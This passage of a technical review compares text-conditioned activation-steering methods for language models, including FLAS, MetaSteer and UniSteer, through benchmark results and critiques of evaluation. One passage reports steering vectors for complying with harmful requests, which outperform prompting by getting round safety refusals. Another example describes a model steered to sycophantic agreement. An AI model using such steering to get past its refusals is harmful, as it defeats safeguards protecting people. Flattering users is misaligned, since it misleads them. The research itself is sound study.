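FLAS scored 1.015 on held-out concepts with Gemma-2-2B and 1.113 with Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.608 and 0.934 for HyperSteer. Jin and colleagues took HyperSteer's scores from its own paper but tested FLAS on different held-out concepts, drawing 100 of their own because AxBench does not publish its list. The choice of concepts hardly affects FLAS's score, which was 1.003 on a larger set of 500. They also used T = 2 throughout, whereas AxBench's usual procedure picks the best strength for each concept. The lead on Gemma-2-2B is too large for the choice of concepts to explain, but its exact size is uncertain.

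In one example, Gemma-2-2B was steered toward the concept "numerical references or identifiers" and asked why stars are invisible in the city. It wrote that 181,000 artificial lights illuminate the night sky and that rural areas "might exhibit 75 stars". The description clearly affected the answer, but the numbers are nonsense. The judge gave the answer 1 for the concept, 2 for following the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2.

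Jin and colleagues trained several altered versions of FLAS to find out which parts matter. All these scores are for held-out concepts on Gemma-2-2B:

| Version | AxBench score |
|---|---|
| Standard FLAS, three steps | 1.015 |
| No cross-attention to the description | 0.109 |
| One step | 0.837 |
| Two steps | 0.970 |
| Ten steps | 1.020 |
| No diversity penalty | 0.932 |
| No self-attention between tokens | 0.969 |
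| Two blocks instead of one | 1.009 |
| Three blocks instead of one | 0.996 |

Without cross-attention, FLAS still scores 0.109, presumably because some concepts turn up anyway. The drop rules out a general change of style as the source of FLAS's full score, since that change would remain without the description. But it doesn't show how much of the description's meaning FLAS uses, because a network that picked out only the word "numerical" could do well on many AxBench concepts. Shuffling the description's words, or swapping in a closely related description, would be a more informative test.

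One-step FLAS processes the description only once and moves the activation in a straight line. It still scores 0.837, so most of the effect does not depend on gradual movement. HyperSteer scores 0.608, so more than half of FLAS's lead over it comes from something other than the extra steps. The most likely reason is that even one-step FLAS can edit each token differently, while HyperSteer adds the same vector at every token.

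Jin and colleagues argue that the extra steps help because good steering has to follow a curve. But taking three steps also runs the block three times in succession, each time looking up the description from the new activation, so the advantage might come simply from more computation. Adding blocks to the three-step version didn't help, but that version may already have had enough computation. They do not report results for one step with three blocks, the comparison that would decide between these explanations.

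Removing the diversity penalty does less harm at T = 2 than at higher strengths. Without it, the average concept rating levels off near 1.05 at about T = 1.5 and then declines, while in standard FLAS it continues to rise, reaching 1.33 at T = 4. At T = 4, fluency is about 0.2 without the penalty and 0.85 with it. The text loss alone therefore trains the network to use the description, but too much of the resulting edit is common to all descriptions, and strengthening the edit damages the text without adding more of the concept.

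### The shape of the paths

Jin and colleagues also examined the paths, using the version with ten steps. The activation first moves in much the same direction for every concept, then bends sharply toward a region specific to the concept. At T = 2, the later velocities have cosine similarities above 0.7 with each other, but below 0.25 with the early ones. Separately, they measured the total edits at different tokens with the standard version and found an average cosine similarity of 0.294, compared with 1 for a fixed steering vector.

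They conclude that effective steering requires curved paths that vary between tokens. The evidence for variation between tokens is fairly good. The evidence for curvature is weaker, because the diversity penalty applies only to the last step. Training rewards the network for making the ends of the paths differ between concepts but lets the beginnings stay the same, which is the pattern they found. Plotting the paths of the version trained without the penalty would show how much of the curvature the penalty causes.

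Editing each token according to its activation can also make the system more fragile. When Yang and colleagues retrained both systems and switched the prompts from English to four other languages, the gain in concept expression fell from 1.06 to 0.47 for FLAS but stayed at about 0.80 for HyperSteer.

FLAS transfers to other models, although each one needs its own trained block. On Qwen3-4B it scored 0.960, even though the training concepts came from features of Gemma. A later version for Qwen3-8B omits self-attention between tokens, which had made only a small difference on Gemma.

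### More descriptions in training

A steering network has to learn how descriptions in general relate to edits, so its performance depends heavily on how many different descriptions it is trained on. Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on between 10 and about 16,000 descriptions, with 72 prompts for each. Each tenfold increase in the number of training descriptions raised the score on unseen descriptions by roughly the same amount. The cross-attention variant scored higher than the others at every training-set size.

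More descriptions also made training cheaper per concept. A single ReFT-r1 vector takes about 666 teraFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations. Sun and colleagues measured how much computing HyperSteer needed to reach the same loss on ten concepts from its training set, and divided by the total number of concepts. They fitted the curve

cost per concept = 87.7 + 1521 × e^(−0.0034n)

where n is the number of concepts. By this formula, HyperSteer becomes cheaper than separate vectors at about 285 concepts, and the cost eventually approaches 88 teraFLOPs. For somebody who needs only a dozen behaviours, separate vectors take less computing.

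FLAS also improves with more training concepts. Jin and colleagues trained it on sets of 9 and 500 concepts, and on larger sets of about 1,900, about 5,500 and 16,000. The held-out score rose with each increase and showed no sign of levelling off. Nearly all the improvement was in the concept rating, while instruction following and fluency hardly changed. Training on more descriptions seems to help the network use the words in a description, not just make gentler edits.

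FLAS's scores also varied less between held-out concepts when it was trained on more concepts. The standard deviation fell from 0.364 with 500 training concepts to 0.241 with 16,000. A plausible explanation is that a larger training set is more likely to include something similar to a new description. If so, adding thousands more SAE labels would not necessarily teach the network what "Be tactful" means.

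Yang and colleagues found that HyperSteer kept much of its effect with only a few examples per concept, whereas FLAS needed more.

### MetaSteer puts the description back in the prompt

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, also describe a system that accepts new concepts without further training, but it works quite differently. They add a LoRA adapter to the target model, which is a small trainable correction to its weight matrices. The adapter changes the four matrices of the attention mechanism in every layer. For each matrix W, the model uses

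W' = W + ABᵀ

where A and B are narrow matrices of rank 16. After training, this correction is the same for every concept.

The adapted model gets the concept to express from its prompt, according to the paper's appendix. The user's message has the request under the heading "Instruction" and the description under the heading "Steering Direction". The target model processes the description along with the rest of the prompt. There is no separate condition encoder or steering network, and no edit exists apart from the prompt. MetaSteer is a model fine-tuned to respond to a particular field in its prompt, so it belongs with prompt steering at least as much as with activation steering.

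The mathematics in the paper fits this description. For two tokens with activations zᵢ and zⱼ, the adapter changes the score that determines how much token i draws on token j by

δᵢⱼ = zᵢMzⱼᵀ / √d

where M is a fixed matrix that depends on the original weights and the adapter, and d is the length of the activations. The change depends on both tokens, so a fixed adapter can have different effects in different contexts. Some of the tokens j belong to the description. The adapter can make the response draw on them more heavily, and this is probably much of what it does.

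A hypernetwork could instead generate a new adapter for each description. *HyperSteer* mentions this as a possible extension, and *vSFT* (2026) reviews systems that do it for task descriptions. In these systems, the description determines the adapter's weights and need not appear in the prompt.

### Training on preferences

Jafari and colleagues trained the adapter with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses. The preferred response y⁺ shows the concept, and the rejected one y⁻ does not. Let ρ be the amount by which the adapter has raised the log-probability of a response, compared with the original model. The loss for a pair is

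L = −log σ(0.1 × (ρ(y⁺) − ρ(y⁻)))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start both ρ are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the adapter raises the log-probability of y⁺ by 6 and lowers that of y⁻ by 4, the difference is 10 and the loss falls to 0.31.

The preference pairs teach the model less about the words in a description than they could. For each instruction, Jafari and colleagues use the same rejected response with every concept, and the dataset for the Gemma models contains only 216 different rejected responses. The model is never trained to prefer a response about rental services over one about legal terms when the description is of rental services. It can reduce the loss in part by favouring GPT-4o-mini's concept-heavy style regardless of the description, or by being brief, since preferred responses average 536 characters and rejected ones 703. Pairs in which both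 responses show a concept, but only one matches the description, would require the model to use the description.

The adapted model still uses the description. On Gemma-2-2B, its average concept rating was 1.42, compared with 0.74 for Jafari and colleagues' own run of prompt steering. The adapter also works with plainer requests than AxBench labels. When the steering field contained a request to respond in a given language, the combined score for language and relevance rose from 81.1 to 85.8 out of 100 on the same model. The improvement is smaller because ordinary prompting already does well on this task.

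### Why MetaSteer's scores are not comparable

Jafari and colleagues report AxBench scores for MetaSteer of 1.51 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.52 on Gemma-2-9B, while FLAS scores 1.015 and 1.113. This gap may overstate MetaSteer's advantage, because Jafari and colleagues also report a much higher score for prompt steering on Gemma-2-2B than the other two papers do (1.05 instead of 0.762).

The way they combine the ratings probably explains much of the difference. AxBench computes a harmonic mean for each response, and then averages these over all responses. The published figures for MetaSteer match a different calculation, which averages each rating first and then takes one harmonic mean. For Gemma-2-2B, the average ratings are 1.42, 1.47 and 1.67, and

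3 / (1/1.42 + 1/1.47 + 1/1.67) = 1.51

The same calculation reproduces all twelve AxBench scores in their main table to within 0.01. Its result is never lower than AxBench's, because a single zero rating no longer reduces a response's whole score to zero. For example, if one response has ratings of 0, 2 and 2 and another has 2, 2 and 2, AxBench gives them scores of 0 and 2, which average 1.0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 2 and 2, and a score of 1.5.

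Ranking MetaSteer against HyperSteer or FLAS would first require recomputing MetaSteer's score from the individual responses. Even then, the test concepts would differ. The training data would also differ, because the Gemma adapters learned from longer responses to concepts from a Llama model.

The paper's own comparison with prompt steering is fairer because both scores come from the same calculation. MetaSteer scores higher on all six models tested. But the prompt-steering baseline uses instructions that another language model wrote from the concept, while MetaSteer uses the bare description in its own template. Giving the unmodified model the same message, including the "Steering Direction" field, would isolate what the adapter adds, but Jafari and colleagues do not report this test.

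A similar problem affects their geometric analysis. They compare MetaSteer's displacement of the activations with difference-of-means vectors for 150 concepts, and find closer agreement for changes of language or format than for styles of argument. But they measure this displacement by comparing activations with and without the concept applied. Adding a description to a prompt changes the activations even in a model without an adapter, so the measurement mixes the effect of the words with the effect of the training.

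## Editing activations with a text-conditioned flow

Like FLAS, UniSteer moves an activation in small steps along a velocity field that depends on a description. FLAS learns its field by training to make certain responses more likely, whereas Shi and colleagues train UniSteer to generate activations. Given the description "Be evil.", it should turn random noise into vectors like those the target model computes while processing an evil response. To edit an activation, UniSteer moves it partway back to noise and then forward again under a new description.

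### Learning what activations look like

The training method is flow matching, which is best known from image generation. Each step takes a real activation a₁ from the corpus, along with its text condition c, layer ℓ and token position i. The software draws a noise vector a₀ of the same length, with each number coming from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It also draws a random time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two vectors:

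a_t = (1 − t)a₀ + t·a₁

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the real activation. Between these times it moves in a straight line with the constant velocity a₁ − a₀. The network v has to predict this velocity from the mixture, and the loss is the average squared error:

L = E‖v(a_t, t, c, ℓ, i) − (a₁ − a₀)‖²

Suppose each activation is a single number. With a₀ = −1, a₁ = 3 and t = 0.25, the mixture is −0.75 + 0.75 = 0 and the correct velocity is 4. With a₀ = 1, a₁ = −3 and the same t, the mixture is also 0, but the correct velocity is −4. Since the mixture doesn't distinguish the two cases, the network's best prediction is the average of the two velocities, weighted by how common each case is. The description changes the weights. If activations near 3 are typical of "Be evil." and activations near −3 are not, the best prediction under "Be evil." is close to 4. The average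 varies from place to place, so the learned paths can bend even though every training path is straight.

Shi and colleagues trained a separate network of this kind for each target model, running ten epochs on two graphics processors. Each network is a diffusion transformer, an architecture first used for images.

This objective is convenient because training needs no backpropagation through the target model. Unlike with HyperSteer and FLAS, however, training doesn't test whether an edited activation changes what the model writes. This is a concern because directions that detected a concept well on AxBench often steered poorly. The labels are also a problem. They cover even tokens such as the commas in an evil response, so the network learns that most evil activations look fairly ordinary.

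*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a flow model can learn realistic activations. They trained one on a billion activations from web text, without any descriptions. With at least 20 sampling steps, its output was hard to distinguish from real activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. To repair activations steered with an ordinary vector, they mixed in noise and used the flow model to remove it. This gave more fluent text for the same amount of the concept, with both SAE features and persona vectors. UniSteer's flow model has to produce the change in behaviour as well as keep the activations realistic.

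### Back towards noise and forward again

An edit needs a source condition that describes the activation as it is, a target condition that describes the desired activation, and a turning point τ between 0 and 1. The system first follows the source-conditioned velocity field backwards from time 1 to time τ. It then follows the target-conditioned field forwards from τ to 1 and puts the result back into the target model's middle layer.

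Shi and colleagues call the first part flow inversion. Unlike the repair method of Luo and colleagues, it adds no random noise, so the same activation always reaches the same intermediate point. If the two conditions were identical and the steps infinitely small, the second part would retrace the first and return the original activation. Apart from numerical error, any change therefore comes from the difference between the conditions. The path Jin and colleagues define for FLAS does not pass through noise.

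The turning point τ controls the strength of the edit. With τ near 1, the activation hardly moves from its starting position, while with τ = 0 it goes all the way back to noise.

Experience with images suggests that this way of editing can change more than the user asked for. In *FlowEdit*, Kulikov, Kleiner and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 pictures of cats and edited them into dogs. They knew the exact starting noise for each picture, so inversion errors could not affect the result. Going through the noise still changed the pictures more than their own direct route did, with a mean squared difference of 2,239 against 1,376. A path through noise can pair a source picture with a rather distant target picture. Editing activations this way might likewise cause unwanted changes to the topic or the facts in an answer. Stopping part-way probably reduces the risk but weakens the edit.

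### A one-dimensional example

In a simple case, we can calculate exactly how far such an edit moves an activation. Suppose again that an activation is one number, and that activations under each condition follow a normal distribution. The source condition has mean μ_source, the target condition has mean μ_target, and both have standard deviation σ.

At time τ, the mixtures for a condition with mean μ also follow a normal distribution. Its mean is τμ and its spread is

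s = √((1 − τ)² + τ²σ²)

In one dimension, paths cannot cross, so an activation keeps its rank within the distribution. One that starts half a spread above the source mean is still half a spread above the mean of the mixtures at time τ. The forward pass then reads this position relative to the target distribution and preserves the new rank. Working this through gives

edited activation = a + (μ_target − μ_source)(1 − στ/s)

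In an example with σ = 1, a source mean of 1, a target mean of 4, an activation of 1.5 and τ = 0.5, s is about 0.71. The backward pass takes the activation to 0.5 × 1 + 0.71 × 0.5, or about 0.85. Under the target condition the mixtures have a mean of 2, so 0.85 is about 1.62 spreads below it. The forward pass ends 1.62 below the target mean, at 2.38. The edit adds 0.88 to the activation, which is 29% of the gap of 3 between the means. With τ = 0.9, it would add less than 1% of the gap.

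In this example, the shift is the same for every activation, so flows and inversion reduce to adding a scaled difference of means, which is the oldest kind of steering vector. UniSteer can do something different only when real activations depart from the example, such as when the two conditions have different spreads or the activations form several clusters. The edit then depends on where the activation starts. Real activations surely depart from the example, but it doesn't show by how much.

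The scale of the activations also matters. At τ = 0.5, a coordinate with a spread of 0.1 would move 90% of the gap, while one with a spread of 10 would move only 0.5%. Luo and colleagues avoid this by rescaling every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1 before adding noise. The published equations for UniSteer don't include this step. If the code doesn't either, a single value of τ edits some coordinates strongly and others hardly at all.

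### The guidance scale

The edits in the example fall well short of the target. UniSteer strengthens them with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. During training, the software randomly replaces some text conditions with an empty one, written ∅, so the same network also learns the velocity for activations in general. At each step of an edit it computes both velocities and exaggerates the difference between them. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the rule for the image version of the architecture that UniSteer uses. In terms of velocities it is

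v_guided = v(∅) + w(v(c) − v(∅))

where w is the guidance scale. With w = 1 the empty condition cancels out and the flow is the one learned in training. If v(∅) = 2 and v(c) = 2.5, a scale of 10 gives a velocity of 2 + 10 × 0.5 = 7.

The Gaussian example extends easily to guidance. If activations under the empty condition also have spread σ, around a mean μ_∅, guidance has the same effect as moving the target mean to

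μ_∅ + w(μ_target − μ_∅)

It multiplies the target's offset from the average activation by w. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derived the same multiplication for a more realistic model, in which each condition covers several clusters. They also found that stronger guidance makes the results less varied by concentrating them around a single point. Tests on large image models showed the same effect. If this carries over to activations, strong guidance would make the edited activations for different tokens and questions more alike than real ones.

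The next table lists the settings Shi and colleagues used, with the shift the Gaussian example would predict for σ = 1, assuming an empty source condition. RECAST is the dataset of checkable rules.

| Benchmark | τ | Steps in each direction | Guidance scales tried | Predicted shift without guidance | Predicted shift with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.5 | 15 | 8 to 29 | 29% of the gap | 2.3 to 8.5 gaps |
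| TruthfulQA | 0.5 | 10 | 5 to 25 | 29% | 1.5 to 7.3 gaps |
| AxBench | 0.4 | 30 | 50 to 70 | 45% | 22 to 31 gaps |
| RECAST | 0.9 | 1 | 5 to 30 | 0.6% | 0.03 to 0.18 gaps |

On the first three benchmarks, the guided edit would far overshoot the target. In the worked example, even the smallest scale for Persona would move the activation from 1.5 to about 8.5, while typical target activations lie between 3 and 5. The flow was trained to produce activations typical of the description, and an edit this large no longer does that.

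The real shifts are probably smaller, since the trained network may not follow the formula so far from its training data. Still, image generation uses much lower scales. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* reports that a scale of 1.5 was enough to raise image quality sharply, and Kulikov and colleagues used 3.5 for the source and 13.5 for the target with one of their models. According to Song and Lai's *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency* (2025), high scales often cause oversaturated colours and unrealistic artifacts. A scale of 50 for activations is not directly comparable with the same scale for images, because the effect depends on how far apart the two velocities are.

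The most likely explanation for the high scales is that v(c) and v(∅) may be very close together. This would happen if most tokens in a response look much the same whatever the condition, and the edit would then need a large multiplier to have any effect. AxBench descriptions are often about particular words or topics that appear in only a few tokens, which would explain why they need the highest scales. Large spreads in unscaled activations would have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues do not separate these explanations.

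None of the ranges in the table includes w = 1, so the benchmark scores are for the flow with strong extrapolation and do not measure how well the learned distributions would steer by themselves.

Guidance also increases the computation needed for each edit. On AxBench, editing one activation takes 30 steps backward and 30 forward. Each guided step runs the network twice, so an edit takes 90 runs if only the forward pass is guided and 120 if both passes are. By comparison, FLAS needs three runs of its block.

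### Whether only the text changes

Shi and colleagues present UniSteer as a single interface for many tasks, where users change the text condition instead of training a new module. This is true of the weights, since the same trained network handles evil, truthfulness and references to a topic. No baseline in their comparison works this way.

But Shi and colleagues also tuned the turning point, the number of steps and the guidance scale separately for each benchmark and target model. The guidance scales for AxBench don't overlap with those for the other benchmarks. There is no rule for choosing these settings for a new description. A trait such as "Be tactful" might call for the Persona settings, and a topic for the AxBench ones, but many descriptions combine the two. The user would have to try several scales and look at the output, much as with an ordinary steering vector. Cai, Liu and colleagues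 (2026) note in *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection* that guidance in image flow models is often sensitive to the choice of scale.

In UniSteer's favour, the strength is chosen for each benchmark rather than for each description. All three Persona traits share a setting on a given model, and so do all ten AxBench concepts, so only the text changes within a benchmark. AxBench's own procedure is more generous and picks a strength for each concept. UniSteer removes the need for a new dataset and new training, but it still requires some search for a strength.

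UniSteer's search may also have slightly inflated its results. For three of the four baselines, Shi and colleagues chose the strength on a validation split and then reported test results. They mention no such split when describing UniSteer's search.

### Results on single behaviours

The tests cover the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Of the four baselines, one adds a difference of means to the activation, and RepE adds the main direction along which examples with and without the behaviour differ. LoReFT learns a correction that is confined to a few directions and varies in size with the activation. ODESteer learns a function that separates the two kinds of example, then moves the activation along that function's gradient in several steps. All four use the same data mixture as UniSteer.

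| Benchmark and model | No edit | Difference of means | RepE | LoReFT | ODESteer | UniSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona, Llama 1B | 19.37 | 67.33 | 33.67 | 20.76 | 16.60 | **72.03** |
| Persona, Qwen 1.5B | 4.10 | 28.00 | 31.10 | 54.67 | 47.67 | **77.67** |
| Persona, Qwen 7B | 5.10 | 80.67 | 36.67 | 42.78 | 11.67 | **81.75** |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 1B | 63.95 | 65.27 | 63.80 | 70.08 | **72.50** | 68.01 |
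| TruthfulQA, Qwen 1.5B | 54.40 | 56.73 | 54.99 | **73.90** | 63.89 | 71.37 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen 7B | 85.91 | 81.53 | 81.99 | 83.96 | 87.71 | **90.80** |
| AxBench, Llama 1B | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 | **0.42** | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| AxBench, Qwen 1.5B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.10 | **0.74** |
| AxBench, Qwen 7B | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.08 | **0.68** |

UniSteer has the best score in six of the nine rows and is the only method that improves on the unedited model in all nine.

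The Persona test has 20 questions for each of the three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), and ten answers are sampled for each question. A judge model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100. In one example, a user asks whether modern fashion puts novelty above quality. The unedited Qwen 1.5B replies that it has no personal opinions, while the model edited with a sycophantic condition agrees completely.

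UniSteer does best on all three models, but on Qwen 7B it leads the difference of means by only about one point. The Gaussian example suggests that the gap should be small like this for broad traits, yet on Qwen 1.5B it is almost 50 points. The difference of means, the oldest method, probably did so much worse on the smaller Qwen model because its strength was wrong for that model. Shi and colleagues describe a search over strengths or step counts for the other three baselines but not for this one.

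The Persona score also excludes incoherent answers. Judges rate each answer's coherence from 0 to 100 as well as the trait, and the score averages the trait only over answers with coherence above 40. If a method garbled 150 of 200 answers and the other 50 averaged 90 for evil, its score would be 90. The share of discarded answers can differ between methods, and the main table does not show it. Shi and colleagues do plot the trait score against coherence for evil. Luo and colleagues did this for three traits in their own persona tests and compared methods at equal fluency, which is a better basis for ranking them.

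TruthfulQA has 817 questions that tend to draw false answers, and the score is the percentage of answers that a judge model rates as both truthful and informative. UniSteer raised the score by about 4 points on Llama, 17 on Qwen 1.5B and 5 on Qwen 7B. ODESteer and LoReFT both did better on Llama, and LoReFT did better on Qwen 1.5B. Only UniSteer and ODESteer improved on the unedited Qwen 7B, where UniSteer beat ODESteer by about 25 questions. TruthfulQA was not part of the training corpus, which makes these results more impressive than the Persona ones in that respect.

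The AxBench test is small, with ten concepts and ten instructions for each. LoReFT is the only close competitor, winning on Llama and finishing not far behind on Qwen 7B. Yang and colleagues also tested it on Gemma-2-2B, where it raised the average concept rating by 1.21 points out of 2, more than either FLAS or HyperSteer did. Matching such a strong method with one shared network is an achievement, even if the network does not always win.

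UniSteer scored 0.36 to 0.74 on AxBench, while the difference of means scored at most 0.14. Unless that baseline was very badly tuned, UniSteer is clearly doing more than applying a simple shift of a badly chosen size. The flow helps, perhaps because its edit differs between tokens. FLAS scored higher on AxBench, but it was tested on Gemma models and with many more concepts, so the scores do not show which method is better.

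### How far the results generalise

Shi and colleagues state that they designed the training mixture to cover every family of attributes in the benchmarks. It contains the three Persona traits and 500 AxBench concepts of the same kind as the ten in the test, and two of its attributes, hallucination and helpfulness, are closely related to truthfulness. Training the baselines on the same mixture makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it does not show how UniSteer would handle a description from outside these families. This is a large gap, because UniSteer's main attraction is that users can write their own descriptions. Testing it on a family left out of training, such as all the persona traits, would fill the gap.

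The possible damage to other abilities is also largely unknown. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test long answers, multi-turn conversations, or complex reasoning such as multi-step mathematics. These tests are more important because the guidance scales are so high.

They also did not compare UniSteer with prompt steering. A user of Qwen2.5-7B could easily write "Be sycophantic" in the system prompt, and we can't tell from the published scores whether the result would be better or worse than UniSteer's 81.75. Prompting is especially hard to beat on AxBench. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduces a steering vector that beat every other activation method in all twelve of its test settings, but prompting still scored highest on AxBench. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, with prompting among the baselines. They list UniSteer in their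 catalogue but did not test it.

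## Combining several requirements

Users often want several things at once, such as an answer that is short, polite and in German. A steering system can add a separate vector for each requirement, or state them all in a single text condition, called a joint condition. With a velocity field, it can also add up the changes that separate conditions make to the velocity. Some researchers train extra components to make requirements work together. Shi and colleagues chose joint conditions for UniSteer because separately learned directions can interfere with each other.

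### Adding vectors

Suppose that vector u makes a model concise and vector v makes it polite. Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is −0.5, as with u = (1, 0) and v = (−0.5, 0.87). Their sum is (0.5, 0.87). The push towards conciseness is the product of this sum with u:

u·(u + v) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

The push towards politeness is also 0.5, so each requirement gets half the push it would get alone. At a cosine of 0, each would get its full push of 1, and at 0.5 each would get 1.5, which may be too much. Doubling both strengths in the example restores the full push, but the total edit then has length 2, compared with 1.41 for two unit vectors at right angles, and larger edits tend to damage the text.

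This arithmetic applies only at the point where the vectors enter the model. Later layers process the sum nonlinearly, so even vectors at right angles can interfere with each other.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, made their vectors from written instructions. They ran a model on a request with an instruction, such as to answer in the data format JSON, and again on the request alone. They subtracted the activation without the instruction from the one with it, averaged the differences over many requests, and scaled the result to length 1. For format instructions, the strength is

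c = z̄ − h·u

where z̄ is the average product of activation and vector on prompts that contain the instruction. If z̄ is 8 and a new activation already has a product of 5, the edit adds 3. An activation that already reaches 8 stays as it is.

Steering without written instructions raised accuracy on format instructions from about 10% to about 30% across four models. Written instructions alone gave between 60% and 90% accuracy, so the vectors are much weaker than the sentences they came from. Using both noticeably improved accuracy further on two of the four models.

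Stolfo and colleagues then steered Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, to follow two instructions at once. They added each instruction's vector at the layer where it worked best, because earlier attempts to merge several vectors into one had mostly failed. They paired a format instruction with a length instruction, and an instruction to write in lowercase with one to avoid a given word. Accuracy improved on both instructions in each pair, but they measured the two separately, so it is unclear how many answers satisfied both.

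Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, tested the same approach on four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They made difference-of-means vectors for nine target languages, for complying with harmful requests (jailbreaking) and for conciseness. They chose a layer and strength for each vector separately, then used the vectors together without further tuning. They scored the results by the harmonic mean of the answer's relevance and the success rate on each requirement. For comparison, they added instructions such as "The answer should be brief" to the prompt.

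When the requirements were language and jailbreaking, the method scored higher than prompting on average on all four models. It also scored higher on every model when conciseness was added, though results varied more between languages. Prompting probably did worse in these two cases because safety training makes the models refuse harmful requests even when the prompt tells them to comply. Kang and colleagues mention frequent refusals in the prompted answers. The method generally scored lower than prompting when the requirements were only language and conciseness, a comparison more relevant to ordinary users because it doesn't involve jailbreaking.

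Kang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that vectors combine well when they are nearly at right angles. Nearly all their vectors were, but the language and conciseness vectors had a slight positive cosine similarity in later layers. They call the evidence preliminary. By the arithmetic above, a positive cosine should strengthen both pushes, so any harm would have to come from overshooting. The similarity in later layers also does not describe the vectors they added, because they added the language vectors in early layers and the conciseness vector in middle ones.

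### Gates that adjust each strength

A fixed strength is a poor fit for combinations. If an answer is already in German, pushing it further towards German can only get in the way of the other requirements. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, kept the directions fixed but let a small trained function, called a gate, set each strength from the current activation:

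h' = h + α₁d₁ + α₂d₂, with αₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ

Each d is a difference-of-means direction, and training adjusts only w and b. The method edits every layer and uses separate gates for each one. In joint training, both edits are active while the gates are trained on example answers that meet both requirements, so each gate can adapt to the other's effect.

One test covered nine models and 126 pairs of requirements, each combining one of nine languages with one of 14 behaviours, such as formal, humorous or truthful writing. The score is the harmonic mean of the separate ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100.

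| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Vectors with constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Separately trained gates | 64.8 |
| Written instructions | 72.4 |
| Second gate trained with the first one fixed | 78.3 |
| Jointly trained gates | 82.5 |

All four steering methods use the same directions, so poor directions can't explain why constant vectors do so badly. Performance depends on how strongly the method applies each direction, and when. Part of the gain from joint training may also come from the data, since jointly trained gates learn from examples of the exact combination of requirements, while prompting uses no such examples.

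Two other methods for avoiding interference did no better than constant vectors in this test. *K-Steering*, which follows the gradient of a classifier trained on several attributes, scored 43.2. *ORBIT* (2026), which rotates activations within a subspace shared by the attributes and needs no training, scored 48.2.

Gurgurov and colleagues also found that, on Llama-3.1-8B, separately trained gates had the same sign in 71% of cases and jointly trained gates in 39%. Jointly trained gates were also more often strong at the same time. They then divided the length of the combined edit by the sum of the lengths of its parts. This ratio rose from 0.765 with separate gates to 0.793 with joint ones, which they interpret as the edits keeping more of their strength. But the ratio can rise without any change in how much the edits cancel. For two directions at right angles, it is 0.71 when their strengths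 are equal and 0.79 when one is three times as strong as the other.

The gates harm the models' general abilities less than constant vectors do. On four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with pairs of jointly trained gates and 41.6% with pairs of constant vectors. With three requirements, the averages were 61.2% for gates and 39.2% for constant vectors.

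### A joint condition or a sum of velocity changes

UniSteer uses joint conditions instead of adding separate edits together. In training, one sentence describes all the requirements that a response meets, so the network learns what activations look like when they are all met at once. But this method needs training examples that combine requirements, and the condition encoder has to keep each requirement distinct in its output.

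The alternative is to run the network once for each requirement and add up the changes. With v(∅) as the velocity under the empty condition, the two options are

joint: v(c₁ and c₂)

sum: v(∅) + [v(c₁) − v(∅)] + [v(c₂) − v(∅)]

For a perfectly trained flow, we can work out the difference. In UniSteer's mixture of noise and activation, a_t = (1 − t)a₀ + t·a₁, the velocity a₁ − a₀ equals (a_t − a₀)/t. The best prediction therefore depends on the average noise that could have led to a_t. Because the noise is Gaussian, this average is −(1 − t) times the gradient of log p(a_t | c), where p is the probability density of the mixtures under condition c. Subtracting the same expression for the empty condition and applying Bayes' rule gives

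v(c) − v(∅) = ((1 − t)/t) × ∇ log p(c | a_t)

Here p(c | a_t) is the probability that the mixture a_t came from a text that fits the condition. Each change moves the activation in the direction that makes its own condition more likely. The joint change follows the probability that both conditions hold, so it equals the sum of the separate changes plus

((1 − t)/t) × ∇ log [p(c₁, c₂ | a_t) / (p(c₁ | a_t) × p(c₂ | a_t))]

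This extra term disappears if the two conditions are independent given a_t. They generally are not, and noise can make them dependent even if the clean activation determines whether each condition holds.

"Be concise" and "Be brief" describe the same responses. Suppose activations are single numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 in general and 1 for concise responses. Combining the two instructions should then give a mean of 1, but adding their velocity changes gives 2 because it counts the same requirement twice. In this Gaussian case, adding velocity changes is equivalent to adding difference-of-means vectors, so two shifts with a cosine of −0.5 would again halve each other's effect.

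Still, a sum can combine requirements that never appeared together in training, whereas a joint condition for an unfamiliar combination relies on the encoder and the steering network to generalise. No published test seems to compare the two directly on activations, though one would be useful. Shi and colleagues test only joint conditions, and Jin and colleagues leave steering towards several concepts to future work. *Steering Fields* (2026) adds differences between conditional velocities, with an optional term that pushes away from an unwanted condition, but it edits the internal variables of image generators. Its strong results on an image-editing benchmark show that velocity differences can be useful, but not that they would work on a language model's activations.

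### UniSteer on RECAST

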